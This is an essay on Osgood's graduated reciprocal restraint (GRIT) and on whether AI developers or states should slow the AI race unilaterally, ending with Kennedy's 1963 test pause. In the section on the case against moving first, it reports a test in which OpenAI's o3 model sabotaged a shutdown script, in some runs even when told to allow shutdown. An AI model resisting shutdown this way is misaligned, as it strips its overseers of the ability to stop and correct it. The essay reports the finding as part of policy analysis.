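# Graduated reciprocal restraint and unilateral initiatives as templates for slowing AI races

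## What graduated reciprocation is and how it differs from a treaty

Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension reduction, or GRIT, is a strategy for winding down an arms race without negotiating an agreement first. One side announces a small act of restraint, carries it out, and invites the other side to do something comparable. If the other side does, the next step is larger. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out the strategy in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Advocates mostly cite President Kennedy's pause in atmospheric nuclear testing in 1963 and the nuclear withdrawals that George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1991. More recently, some writers have proposed the same method for slowing the competition to build powerful artificial intelligence.

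### The spiral Osgood wanted to reverse

*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a Harvard Crimson article, summarizes the argument Osgood made that October to Tocsin, a Harvard student disarmament group. He argued that every Cold War move drew a matching military move from the other camp and created a "psychological mirror image", in which each side saw the other as the aggressor. For example, a government might build bombers because it fears an attack. Its rival sees the bombers but not the fear, and builds missiles, which the first government takes as proof that it was right to worry. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (Collins, 1998) sets out one reading of the Cold War in which the entire conflict was a tragedy of this kind, with two defensive powers convincing each other of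 their bad intentions. Disarmament talks seemed futile to Osgood in that atmosphere.

Osgood hoped that because both governments answered hostile moves so promptly, they might answer friendly ones too. His evidence was slight. Early in 1961 the Soviet Union had freed the airmen of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane it had shot down, Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights were over, and Osgood thought the press in both countries had markedly changed how it portrayed the other side.

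A government may lose a war if it doesn't answer a threat, but it can keep a concession without giving anything in return. Quick replies to threats are therefore poor evidence that governments will reply quickly to concessions. Most of Osgood's rules make sense as attempts to address this problem, by limiting what a side loses if its offer goes unanswered and by giving the other side some reason to reply.

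The basic unit of the strategy is the unilateral initiative, an act of restraint that one side takes without a prior agreement. At Harvard, Osgood described it as activity that is peaceful in itself and offers a "template for equivalent activities on the other side". One example was to make the American early-warning system work in both directions, so that it would also show the Soviet Union that no American attack was on its way. This would ruin any plan to strike first, but a country without such a plan would lose very little. Theorists call such an act a costly signal because a rival with hostile aims would lose too much by faking it. Osgood's other example, withdrawing from some foreign bases, is less clear-cut because a country might leave a base just to save money. Going back could also take years, so withdrawal is a poor example of a reversible step, meaning one that the initiator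 can undo quickly and with little loss.

### The rules

Osgood gave a set of ground rules for initiatives, and Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine of the American Northwest, later reprinted several of them in a survey of the idea. In plain words, and with the reasoning filled in where it isn't obvious, they come to this:

1. Announce the step before taking it, and present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. A rival can easily put a single unexplained gesture down to budget trouble.
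2. Invite an answer in some form, but don't demand one. An answer (the usual word is reciprocation) is the rival's own act of restraint, and it need not be the same act.
3. Carry out the step on the announced schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
4. Keep going for a considerable time, even if no answer comes and even if a crisis breaks out somewhere else. First offers look like tricks, and a rival needs time to decide that they aren't.
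5. Choose steps that the rival can check. Osgood told the Harvard students that others will misunderstand words until deeds clarify them.
6. Keep the means of defence. In 1962 this meant enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack.
7. Fit the risk of later steps to the answers received. Good answers justify bolder steps.
8. Vary the steps, by place and by kind: scientific, cultural, economic and legal as well as military. Osgood also wanted the rival to be unable to predict the next step until its announcement, presumably so that nobody could prepare in advance to exploit it or explain it away.
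9. If the rival exploits a step, respond firmly, but only at that point. Undo the gain and carry on with the rest of the programme.

Osgood also required initiatives to be sincere, because if a government used them as propaganda, its allies and enemies would soon notice and treat them that way.

Once the initiator has announced a step, it carries out that step unconditionally, but the other side's responses determine how large later steps become. An initiator who gets no response keeps making offers but keeps them small. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz held that an initiative is genuine only if no demand for a matching act comes before or after it. He also opposed any step so extensive that it made reciprocity impossible. A side that has already given away everything it could trade has nothing left to offer in the next round.

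Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation specialist who argued in 2021 for using GRIT between the United States and Russia, notes that Osgood's 1980 restatement has ten criteria and puts much more emphasis than his earlier version on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. She also reports an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaved well over small matters will behave well when more is at stake, and that each round of exchange raises the temptation to cheat. I find no good reply to this in GRIT's rules. Small steps limit what the initiator loses early on, but they give little information about how the rival will act once it has much to gain from betrayal.

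### Neighbouring strategies

People in the 1960s often confused GRIT with unilateral disarmament, but Horowitz carefully distinguished them. In unilateral disarmament, a country rapidly dismantles all its forces, or at least its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. Supporters expect the other side to follow, and they accept the military risk because they think a continued arms race is riskier. GRIT is far more modest, since the initiator keeps its defences throughout. Horowitz also describes a unilateral arms limitation system, in which a country sets limits on its own forces, publishes its budgets and schedule, and often says what it will do if others take advantage. This system resembles Osgood's programme in its openness, but it aims to regulate a conflict that the country expects to continue.

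Tit for tat comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is usually applied to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a tit-for-tat player holds back in the first round and then copies the other's last move. GRIT also opens with restraint and responds to exploitation. But after one hostile or misread move, two tit-for-tat players can go on punishing each other indefinitely, which is roughly how Osgood saw the Cold War, while a GRIT initiator makes another offer. Tit-for-tat players also choose between the same two options each time, while GRIT steps vary in size and kind, so the initiator has to explain them.

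A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, with or without a time limit, that no treaty requires. Kennedy's testing pause was one. A moratorium can serve as a GRIT step, but a government or company that declares only a moratorium has not told its rivals what it will do next if they stop too.

Parties to a treaty negotiate terms, sign, ratify and take on legal duties, usually with agreed verification (checks that a rival is doing what it says). This can be very slow. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the time between the arrival of nuclear weapons and a working global framework against their spread at about 25 years; the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. GRIT, which Osgood called "more like courtship than marriage", needs no signature and no agreement on which concessions by one side match those by the other.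 But neither side has promised anything enforceable, and they may disagree about whether a given act was a response. Treaties can also break down. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and Russia suspended its part in New START, the treaty on long-range weapons, in 2023. Osgood did not offer GRIT as a replacement for negotiation; he thought it served the same ends and could supply the momentum that talks lacked.

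| Strategy | Who moves first | What the mover promises | How rivals check | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Either side, alone | One announced step, with larger ones if answers come | By their own means; the mover picks steps that are easy to see | The initiator gives up, or a treaty takes over |
| Unilateral disarmament | One side, alone | To give up its forces or nuclear arsenal regardless | By their own means | Nothing remains to dismantle |
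| Tit for tat | Either side, with a friendly opening | Nothing aloud; the player copies the rival's last move | Each player sees the other's last move | Restraint stops after a hostile move and can resume after a friendly one |
| Moratorium | One side, or several in parallel | To halt one activity, sometimes until a date | By their own means, unless the mover admits inspectors | The date passes, or the mover resumes |
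| Negotiated treaty | The parties move together | Legal duties that all of them accept | Through agreed inspections and exchanges of data | A party withdraws, or the term runs out |

How well GRIT can work depends on the kind of contest the two sides are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival gains by accepting the concession and continuing to race, and only the prospect of losing out in later rounds deters it. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back, so the problem is to create that confidence. Osgood's mirror-image diagnosis implies that the Cold War was closer to an assurance game than either government believed.

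Horowitz doubted this, despite some sympathy for the strategy. He argued that its advocates assumed American and Soviet society were converging, and that the ideological conflict would remain even if the two economies did converge. He thought the Cold War rested on national interests that had hardened over many years, and that it was naive to expect good behaviour to overcome them. He also worried about the public in the initiating country, where arms workers owed their jobs to the Cold War and might fear an initiative more than the arms race.

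### What slowing an AI race could mean

In an AI race, companies or states push to train more capable models before their rivals do, each partly because the others are doing it. Two such races now overlap. Frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the most capable level, compete for customers, investors and staff. The most prominent American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China has several strong developers of its own. States compete for power. McNamara names the United States and China as the front-runners and describes leaders who reason that a country lagging in AI will soon lose its standing. The states depend heavily on the companies. During the Cold War the American military often led technological change and civilian industry adapted the results, but today the military relies on civilian innovation. Washington also has less control over AI companies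 than governments have over their own warheads.

A developer that holds back risks its lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. How much of that lead it risks depends on what it holds back. To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. It then refines and tests the model, lets its own staff use it, and may sell access. The developer can hold back at any of these stages.

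Delaying a release is the easiest step to announce and to reverse. It protects the public from possible misuse of the model, but the developer's staff can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one, so the race may hardly slow. Pausing training slows the growth of capabilities more directly. The developer saves the weights and can resume later, so this step is also reversible, but the developer may use the chips for other useful work in the meantime, and a rival would struggle to tell.

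Developers could limit compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models, by capping the size of training runs or the number of chips. Data centres are large physical objects, which may make such limits easier to observe. But a developer that finds more efficient methods can keep advancing under the cap, and a decision not to build a data centre would take a long time to reverse. Developers could also delay using new models in AI research to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. This may well be the step that matters most if AI is speeding up its own development, but it looks like the hardest to observe because all the activity it restricts takes place inside the company.

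Any of these steps could be part of pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A GRIT initiator would presumably begin with something small, such as a short delay before a release, and move on to limits on compute or research use only if rivals reciprocated.

### Models and warheads

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on the nuclear domain to give advice on AI governance, and reviewed 43 of them. They deal with the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Among the institutions, the International Atomic Energy Agency is a favourite model. The full literature is larger,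 since Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without engaging much with a nuclear case, and works that argue for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI. The review has no separate heading for unilateral restraint.

Hatz collects from this literature several differences between AI and nuclear weapons that affect whether restraint in AI can work like restraint in arms. Unlike a warhead, which is a physical object made by a state programme, a model is a file that a developer can copy quickly and store almost anywhere, and nobody can determine its abilities from the outside. If someone publishes the weights, no government can recall them. Private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons early on. AI has also produced nothing like the shared alarm that followed the bombing of Hiroshima, so rivals may disagree about whether there is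 a danger worth slowing down for.

Speed is also on the list, and I suspect it matters more for GRIT than for most other ideas borrowed from nuclear arms control. A stored warhead keeps its value for years, so a government gives up fairly little by offering a few months of restraint, but a stored model soon falls behind newer ones. A developer that keeps a strong model out of its own research also delays its later models, whereas a warhead does nothing to help design its replacement.

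AI is also a general-purpose technology. A company that withholds a model loses income from every industry that would have used it, and the public loses the benefits, whereas a state that scraps a bomber loses only the bomber. Hatz finds that this is why scholars tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an "arms race", though it may include one in military applications. Many prefer the term "technology race".

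AI's reliance on physical hardware makes agreements a little easier to verify. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who argues that verification could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before, if inspections focus on chips and people develop the methods ahead of time. Chips are tangible, and only a few firms supply the advanced ones. But they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

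Hatz thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful despite the differences. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry, warnings about what fails, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical proposals, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. That seems right, but using GRIT to slow AI means transferring a policy directly, which Hatz accepts does require close similarity.

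McNamara explicitly applies graduated reciprocation to AI. He suggests that one power could begin with a voluntary step and then work persistently to persuade the others to reciprocate, arguing that every power has a baseline interest in not endangering humanity's future. His likeliest candidate is the European Union, which gives less priority to military advantage in AI than the United States, China or Russia, and which would find it easier to keep up in a slower race. But these facts also make the EU a weak initiator. American and Chinese developers have little to fear from European models, so European restraint would not reduce any threat to them, and they could fairly suspect the EU of asking them to wait so that it could catch up.

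## Three views on whether AI developers and states should slow first

If the European Union is a weak initiator, the plausible initiators are the companies and governments leading the race. In the second half of 2026, people inside and outside the leading AI companies argued, sometimes bitterly, about whether any of these companies or governments should go first. Some want a company or state to hold back now and see who follows. Others answer that a careful developer or country that slows alone only gives its lead to a careless one. A third group distrusts voluntary restraint, whoever starts it, and wants law or a treaty. Several of the people discussed below partly hold more than one of these views.

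### The case for moving first

A company gives up little by taking a small step, needs nobody's consent, and shows other companies that restraint is possible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a commercial version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his theory, the "race to the top", competitors can adopt a safety technique once a company publishes it. If a company's reputation for a responsible practice attracts good recruits, competitors must match the practice or lose people. When new recruits tell Amodei that a practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice.

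Amodei is the only source for this, and he doesn't name a practice or a company. The rivals he describes copy things that job candidates like. A rival could adopt a safety policy to attract candidates and keep training models as fast as before, so his account gives little reason to think that rivals would copy a delay. He also admits that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

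Two months earlier, in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued that capabilities should grow slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access much like an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety without loosening export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. That sequence fits his theory, though a government with its own worries about AI might have recommended evaluators anyway.

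Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends a much larger step in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He proposes that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It would move the affected staff to products and to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If the pause didn't lead others to do the same, the company would resume training. It would define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is far easier than writing a definition that fits every developer, and would offer to adapt the definition later so that others could join.

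Irving also disputes the common assumption that it is always easier to get a company to promise "we will pause if you do" than to get it to pause. A company that makes this promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do.

Irving's plan resembles GRIT in that the company announces its step, hopes others will reciprocate and keeps the option of reversing it. But Osgood would have started with smaller steps and taken larger ones only as the other side reciprocated, whereas Irving starts by halting frontier training. McNamara has called for graduated reciprocation in AI, but people in the 2026 debate mostly talk about pausing, pacing or racing to the top, and none of those terms implies Osgood's gradual build-up.

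Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a similar sequence for states in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Because he expects that learning to make superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, he thinks the United States needs China's cooperation in any case.

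*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives several reasons for a state to move first without necessarily demanding anything back. The state can act at once, without a long negotiation. Rivals with different forces can each choose a form of restraint that suits them, which could also help in AI, where one company sells access to a secret model and another publishes its weights. These steps also remain available when two governments distrust each other too much to cooperate even where their interests coincide. The rival's response may be late or indirect, but according to the study, an initiative can improve relations even when its motive is purely selfish.

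They concede that rivals have often dismissed such offers as propaganda, that there is no agreed way to check them, and that a sudden reversal can be destabilising. Much of their advice is in line with Osgood's. They say the initiator should make the limits of the step clear and carry it out in public, whether or not anyone responds to it or believes it. They also advise talking to the rival privately before announcing anything.

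Their advice conflicts with his on one point. To get a response, they recommend steps that are hard to reverse and involve enough sacrifice to show genuine interest, whereas a cautious initiator under GRIT wants early steps that involve little sacrifice and can be reversed. In AI, a company's safest step is probably a short delay to a release, but a rival learns very little from that.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording. The signatories accept that no single developer can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", so the petition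 is poor support for a unilateral slowdown. But it does suggest that many of the people building these systems would prefer a mutual slowdown to a mutual race, and an initiator needs someone on the other side who shares that preference.

A few people want companies to stop whether or not anyone follows. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) holds as a moral principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, unconditionally. On this view, a company doesn't need to predict how its rivals will respond before it stops.

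### The case against moving first

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against stopping alone, though he would like the whole world to pause. Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following among people worried about AI, calls the worldwide pause Plan A and hopes it would last decades. Plan C applies if that fails. The companies that take alignment seriously stay as far ahead as possible of those that don't. Near the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause among themselves and use their joint lead for alignment research. They then release a system they hope is safe, just before the other companies can release theirs.

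Lone restraint looks wasteful to him because of its timing. Near the end, researchers could use very advanced AI to help with alignment, so a month of lead should be worth more then than it is now. If a careful company with a six-month lead stops today and nobody follows, it will lose that lead in six months, and less careful companies will manage the last stage.

Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which worried companies must stop whatever their rivals do, worried employees must quit even if they work on safety, and worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China races on. As Alexander defines the position, nobody who holds it has a plan for what happens if the race continues. Irving calls that a straw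 man, since a company can pause for a limited time and then resume.

GRIT also differs from SURA, because an initiator whose offers go unanswered keeps them small and keeps its defences. But the point about the lead still applies, since unanswered steps add up. If the leading company is 26 weeks ahead and halts all development for two weeks while its rivals carry on, it loses a thirteenth of its lead, which seems acceptable for finding out whether anyone will respond. But Osgood told initiators to keep making offers for a considerable time, and six unanswered two-week halts would use up 12 of the 26 weeks. The company could restrict only part of its work and lose less, but then its rivals would have less reason to respond.

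Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with Alexander that the worldwide pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that. He doubts that the two plans conflict as much in practice, because an action that helps one will often help the other, and he expects reasonable versions of stopping to be good even for Plan C. He also differs on the burden of proof, which he places on people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone. He thinks they should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue.

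Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic plan to win the AI race. Both rest on the argument that "we" are the good side and powerful AI is dangerous, so "we" should build it quickly. He cites Alexander's own earlier distinction between logical debate, which works better for people who are right, and violence or rhetoric, which work equally well for anyone. Racing is like violence in this respect, he argues, because any company can decide that it is the careful one and accelerate.

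*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply from Alexander. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one, which seems a larger concession than he suggests. Under Plan C, the leading companies would have to reach an agreement just when breaking it would benefit them most. Wheeler objected to GRIT on the grounds that a rival's good behaviour over small matters does not guarantee good behaviour over large ones. Companies that had never exchanged any restraint would lack even the evidence from small matters.

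Between governments, the argument is mostly about China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank where Michaela Dodge works. They argue that Beijing would welcome limits on AI for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that the rule of law will hold Americans to a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure nobody obeys it in China. Second, it is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

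They don't think inspections could help, because the same model can write a legal brief, a phishing campaign or a protein design with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that the United States should deny chips, chipmaking tools and expertise to China and its allies, and otherwise develop AI as fast as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg write about agreements and say little about one side holding back by itself. Part of their argument still applies, since a government that would break a treaty it had signed is unlikely to honour an offer it never accepted, and a follower gains from any delay by the leader. However, their main complaint about treaties, that the United States would be bound while China cheated, does not apply to a unilateral step that the United States could reverse. If Washington could detect that China was pressing ahead, it could resume immediately.

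Dodge and Hochberg's case for speed also has a gap. They report a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They take such results seriously, and comment that the best counter to a sophisticated AI "is a better one". That may work against a rival's AI, but it doesn't help if a country's own models stop obeying it, which is among the dangers that made Amodei want to slow down.

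Amodei nevertheless opposes stopping or pausing, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Commercial stakes also discourage a slowdown. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market now rests on expectations about AI, and that American developers and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give the lead to China, where freely downloadable models are catching up.

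Whether these arguments defeat the case for slowing alone depends on what the rival wants. Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

The case for holding back depends partly on the payoff from racing against a restrained rival. In an invented example, each side values mutual restraint at 4, a mutual race at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth only 3, because a country that wins the race may still lose control of what it built, the game is an assurance game. In that case, a player who thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from restraint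 and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds.

An initiator can therefore help by raising the rival's estimate of *p*, but if the payoff is 5, this makes no difference in a single round. Dodge and Hochberg, who want "technical overmatch" over China, evidently think the payoff is closer to 5. People who fear losing control of AI think it is closer to 3, or lower.

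### The case against relying on voluntary steps

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September essay by asking who should set the pace. Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But at the time, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf concludes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any that get in its way.

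Karpf is most specific about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators at an AI company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry's own funders match the salaries instead, the evaluators will depend on the people they are meant to check. He expects something like the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent books it audited.

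This is a prediction, since Karpf wrote within days of the proposal and had no example of a captured evaluator. He does suggest that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could become one. Amodei had named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, but Karpf cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not independent enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. The last point may matter most for GRIT, because a rival that doubts an initiative would want evidence from someone the initiator can't dismiss.

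Amodei has since asked for legislation. His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far companies let AI improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development generally. It would also let the government block dangerous models, even ones that a company uses only internally. A law would meet part of the objection, because companies couldn't revise it at will. But Karpf had earlier complained that Amodei only ever wants the government to impose on everyone what Anthropic already does. Karpf would prefer regulators to use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for harm.

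Voluntary steps may also be too small to matter. Häggström compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He changed the 50 to 85 after reading Amodei's second essay, which offers a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Häggström notes that Amodei won't adopt one without guarantees from competitors. Lifland's group modelled that longer wait on generous assumptions and expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months.

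A defender of GRIT would say that first steps should be small and grow as rivals respond. That is a fair reply to objections about the size of one step, but it works less well against the suspicion that a company will take the small step, accept the praise and never take a larger one. Outsiders can't enforce Osgood's requirement of sincerity the way they can enforce a law.

Critics also fear that voluntary restraint will crowd out binding rules. Gyges suspects that embedding METR in Anthropic is an attempt to evade oversight and to sabotage oversight in general. Legislators could treat the companies' own measures as an excuse to wait, and a company that has designed its own limits could have a head start in designing the official ones. Voluntary steps could also help bring about binding rules. Bidgood and Revill advise an initiator to link its step to wider negotiations and to outline its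 future positions, and Amodei does something similar by publishing his draft principles alongside Anthropic's own measures. It is still unclear which effect is stronger in AI, but a company could lower the risk by stating publicly which law would replace its voluntary step.

Lifland combines the two approaches. He supports compulsory risk assessments, tests and evaluators, and he thinks the government should be able to block a model's training and use. He expects many huge problems with this power, because nobody can yet assess a model's risks well enough to avoid contested judgement calls. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

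A serious compulsory pause would look very different from anything a company could do alone. In *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, Weinberg (2026) describes a report by a Berkeley working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Under the group's plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train powerful models, and most or all existing ones would go out of use over time. Their replacements would run approved models quickly and cheaply but would be of no practical use for training new frontier models, even if stolen. The group concludes that such a pause is feasible for at least a decade. Weinberg, a philosopher who had been sceptical about pauses, sees the problem as one of collective action.

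The group's conclusion holds for a scenario in which world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating in reasonable time. The group thus assumes the willingness that Osgood hoped his strategy would create. People who want law or a treaty instead of unilateral steps still need to explain how governments would become willing. Public alarm or a disaster might make them willing, and the staff petition is an attempt to persuade them.

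Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose treaties, would expect a chip treaty to bind only Americans. Treaties are also slow, and voluntary steps are at least available now.

### Four questions that divide them

Much of this dispute is about facts, and people could change their minds if they knew more about four of them.

It is unclear whether the initiatives explain the Cold War successes of 1963 and 1991. If Kennedy and Khrushchev were already close to a test ban, or if Bush and Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway, we can learn little from these cases about how to move an unwilling rival. Dodge and Hochberg prefer other precedents, such as German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record of breaking arms treaties. Bidgood and Revill warn that three cases don't support firm generalisations. They find that a rival's response depends heavily on circumstances, including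 whether it thinks the initiator is sincere, how far each side has developed its weapons, and domestic pressure on leaders.

Nobody will reciprocate restraint they can't see. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, but Karpf doubts they would be independent. Dodge and Hochberg don't believe any arrangement could verify such promises between hostile states. If they are right, the company in Irving's proposal could not tell when to resume training, and the government in Lifland's could only guess whether China had responded.

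The three views also suggest different consequences for a rival that reciprocates. Amodei believes that good conduct attracts talent and customers. If so, a rival could profit from reciprocating some kinds of restraint. The staff who signed the petition believe that competition makes it too damaging for a company to hold back alone, and a company that agrees will presumably hesitate to reciprocate one competitor's restraint while others race on. A state that is behind may fear that reciprocating would make the gap permanent. Dodge and Hochberg argue that a state that is ahead may give up its advantage by doing so.

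There may not be time for a gradual exchange. Osgood could allow months or years for one. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years of slowdown, even a successful exchange of two-week delays is useful mainly as practice, and it has to lead to something much bigger before AI systems can do most of the work of improving themselves.

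## Did Kennedy's 1963 pause on testing produce the test ban?

It is not clear that Kennedy's pause produced the test ban, though advocates of unilateral restraint rely heavily on the case. In June 1963, President Kennedy said the United States would hold no nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held none, and in August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But the three governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to the final round of talks before Kennedy made his pledge.

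### From June to October 1963

In his *American University Commencement* address on 10 June, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union. He praised Russian achievements in science and space, and recalled that the Soviet Union had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War. He also described a "vicious and dangerous cycle" of mutual distrust in which each side armed to counter the other, a diagnosis very close to Osgood's.

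Kennedy then announced two decisions. He, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban, covering tests everywhere. The United States would also not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said. He added that this was no substitute for a binding treaty, but he hoped it would help to achieve one.

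Later accounts sometimes overstate Kennedy's pledge. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, writes that the United States would stop testing its weapons until the governments could reach a treaty. But the pledge still allowed underground tests, and it would lapse if another state tested in the atmosphere. It wouldn't meet Horowitz's strict definition of a genuine initiative, which comes with no demand for a matching act. It looks more like a cooperative first move in tit for tat.

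The Soviet reaction was quick and unusually warm. Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, reports that the authorities turned off their radio jammers so that citizens could hear the speech on Voice of America, and that Pravda and Izvestia printed it in full. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents. On 15 June Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for direct communication in a crisis.

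In early July, Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests (ADST 2016). Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, with Averell Harriman representing the United States and Lord Hailsham Britain. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

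Two more steps followed that autumn. Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union on 9 October, and on 17 October the United Nations General Assembly, with American and Soviet support, called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

### Etzioni's experiment

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave these events their usual name in his 1967 article *The Kennedy Experiment*. He read them as a trial of the idea that one side's conciliatory gestures prompt the other to respond in kind, and that the resulting calmer mood makes serious agreements possible. His main evidence is that within days of Kennedy's speech and pledge, the Soviet Union had publicized the speech, cut back a weapons programme and stopped obstructing the West on smaller matters. Neither side tested in the atmosphere during the negotiations, although no agreement yet prohibited it.

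Etzioni had already campaigned for the policy he was assessing. In February 1962 The Harvard Crimson reported him urging step-by-step arms reductions, starting with conventional weapons and moving on to nuclear ones. He was looking to 1963 for support for his own position, though that doesn't make his reading wrong.

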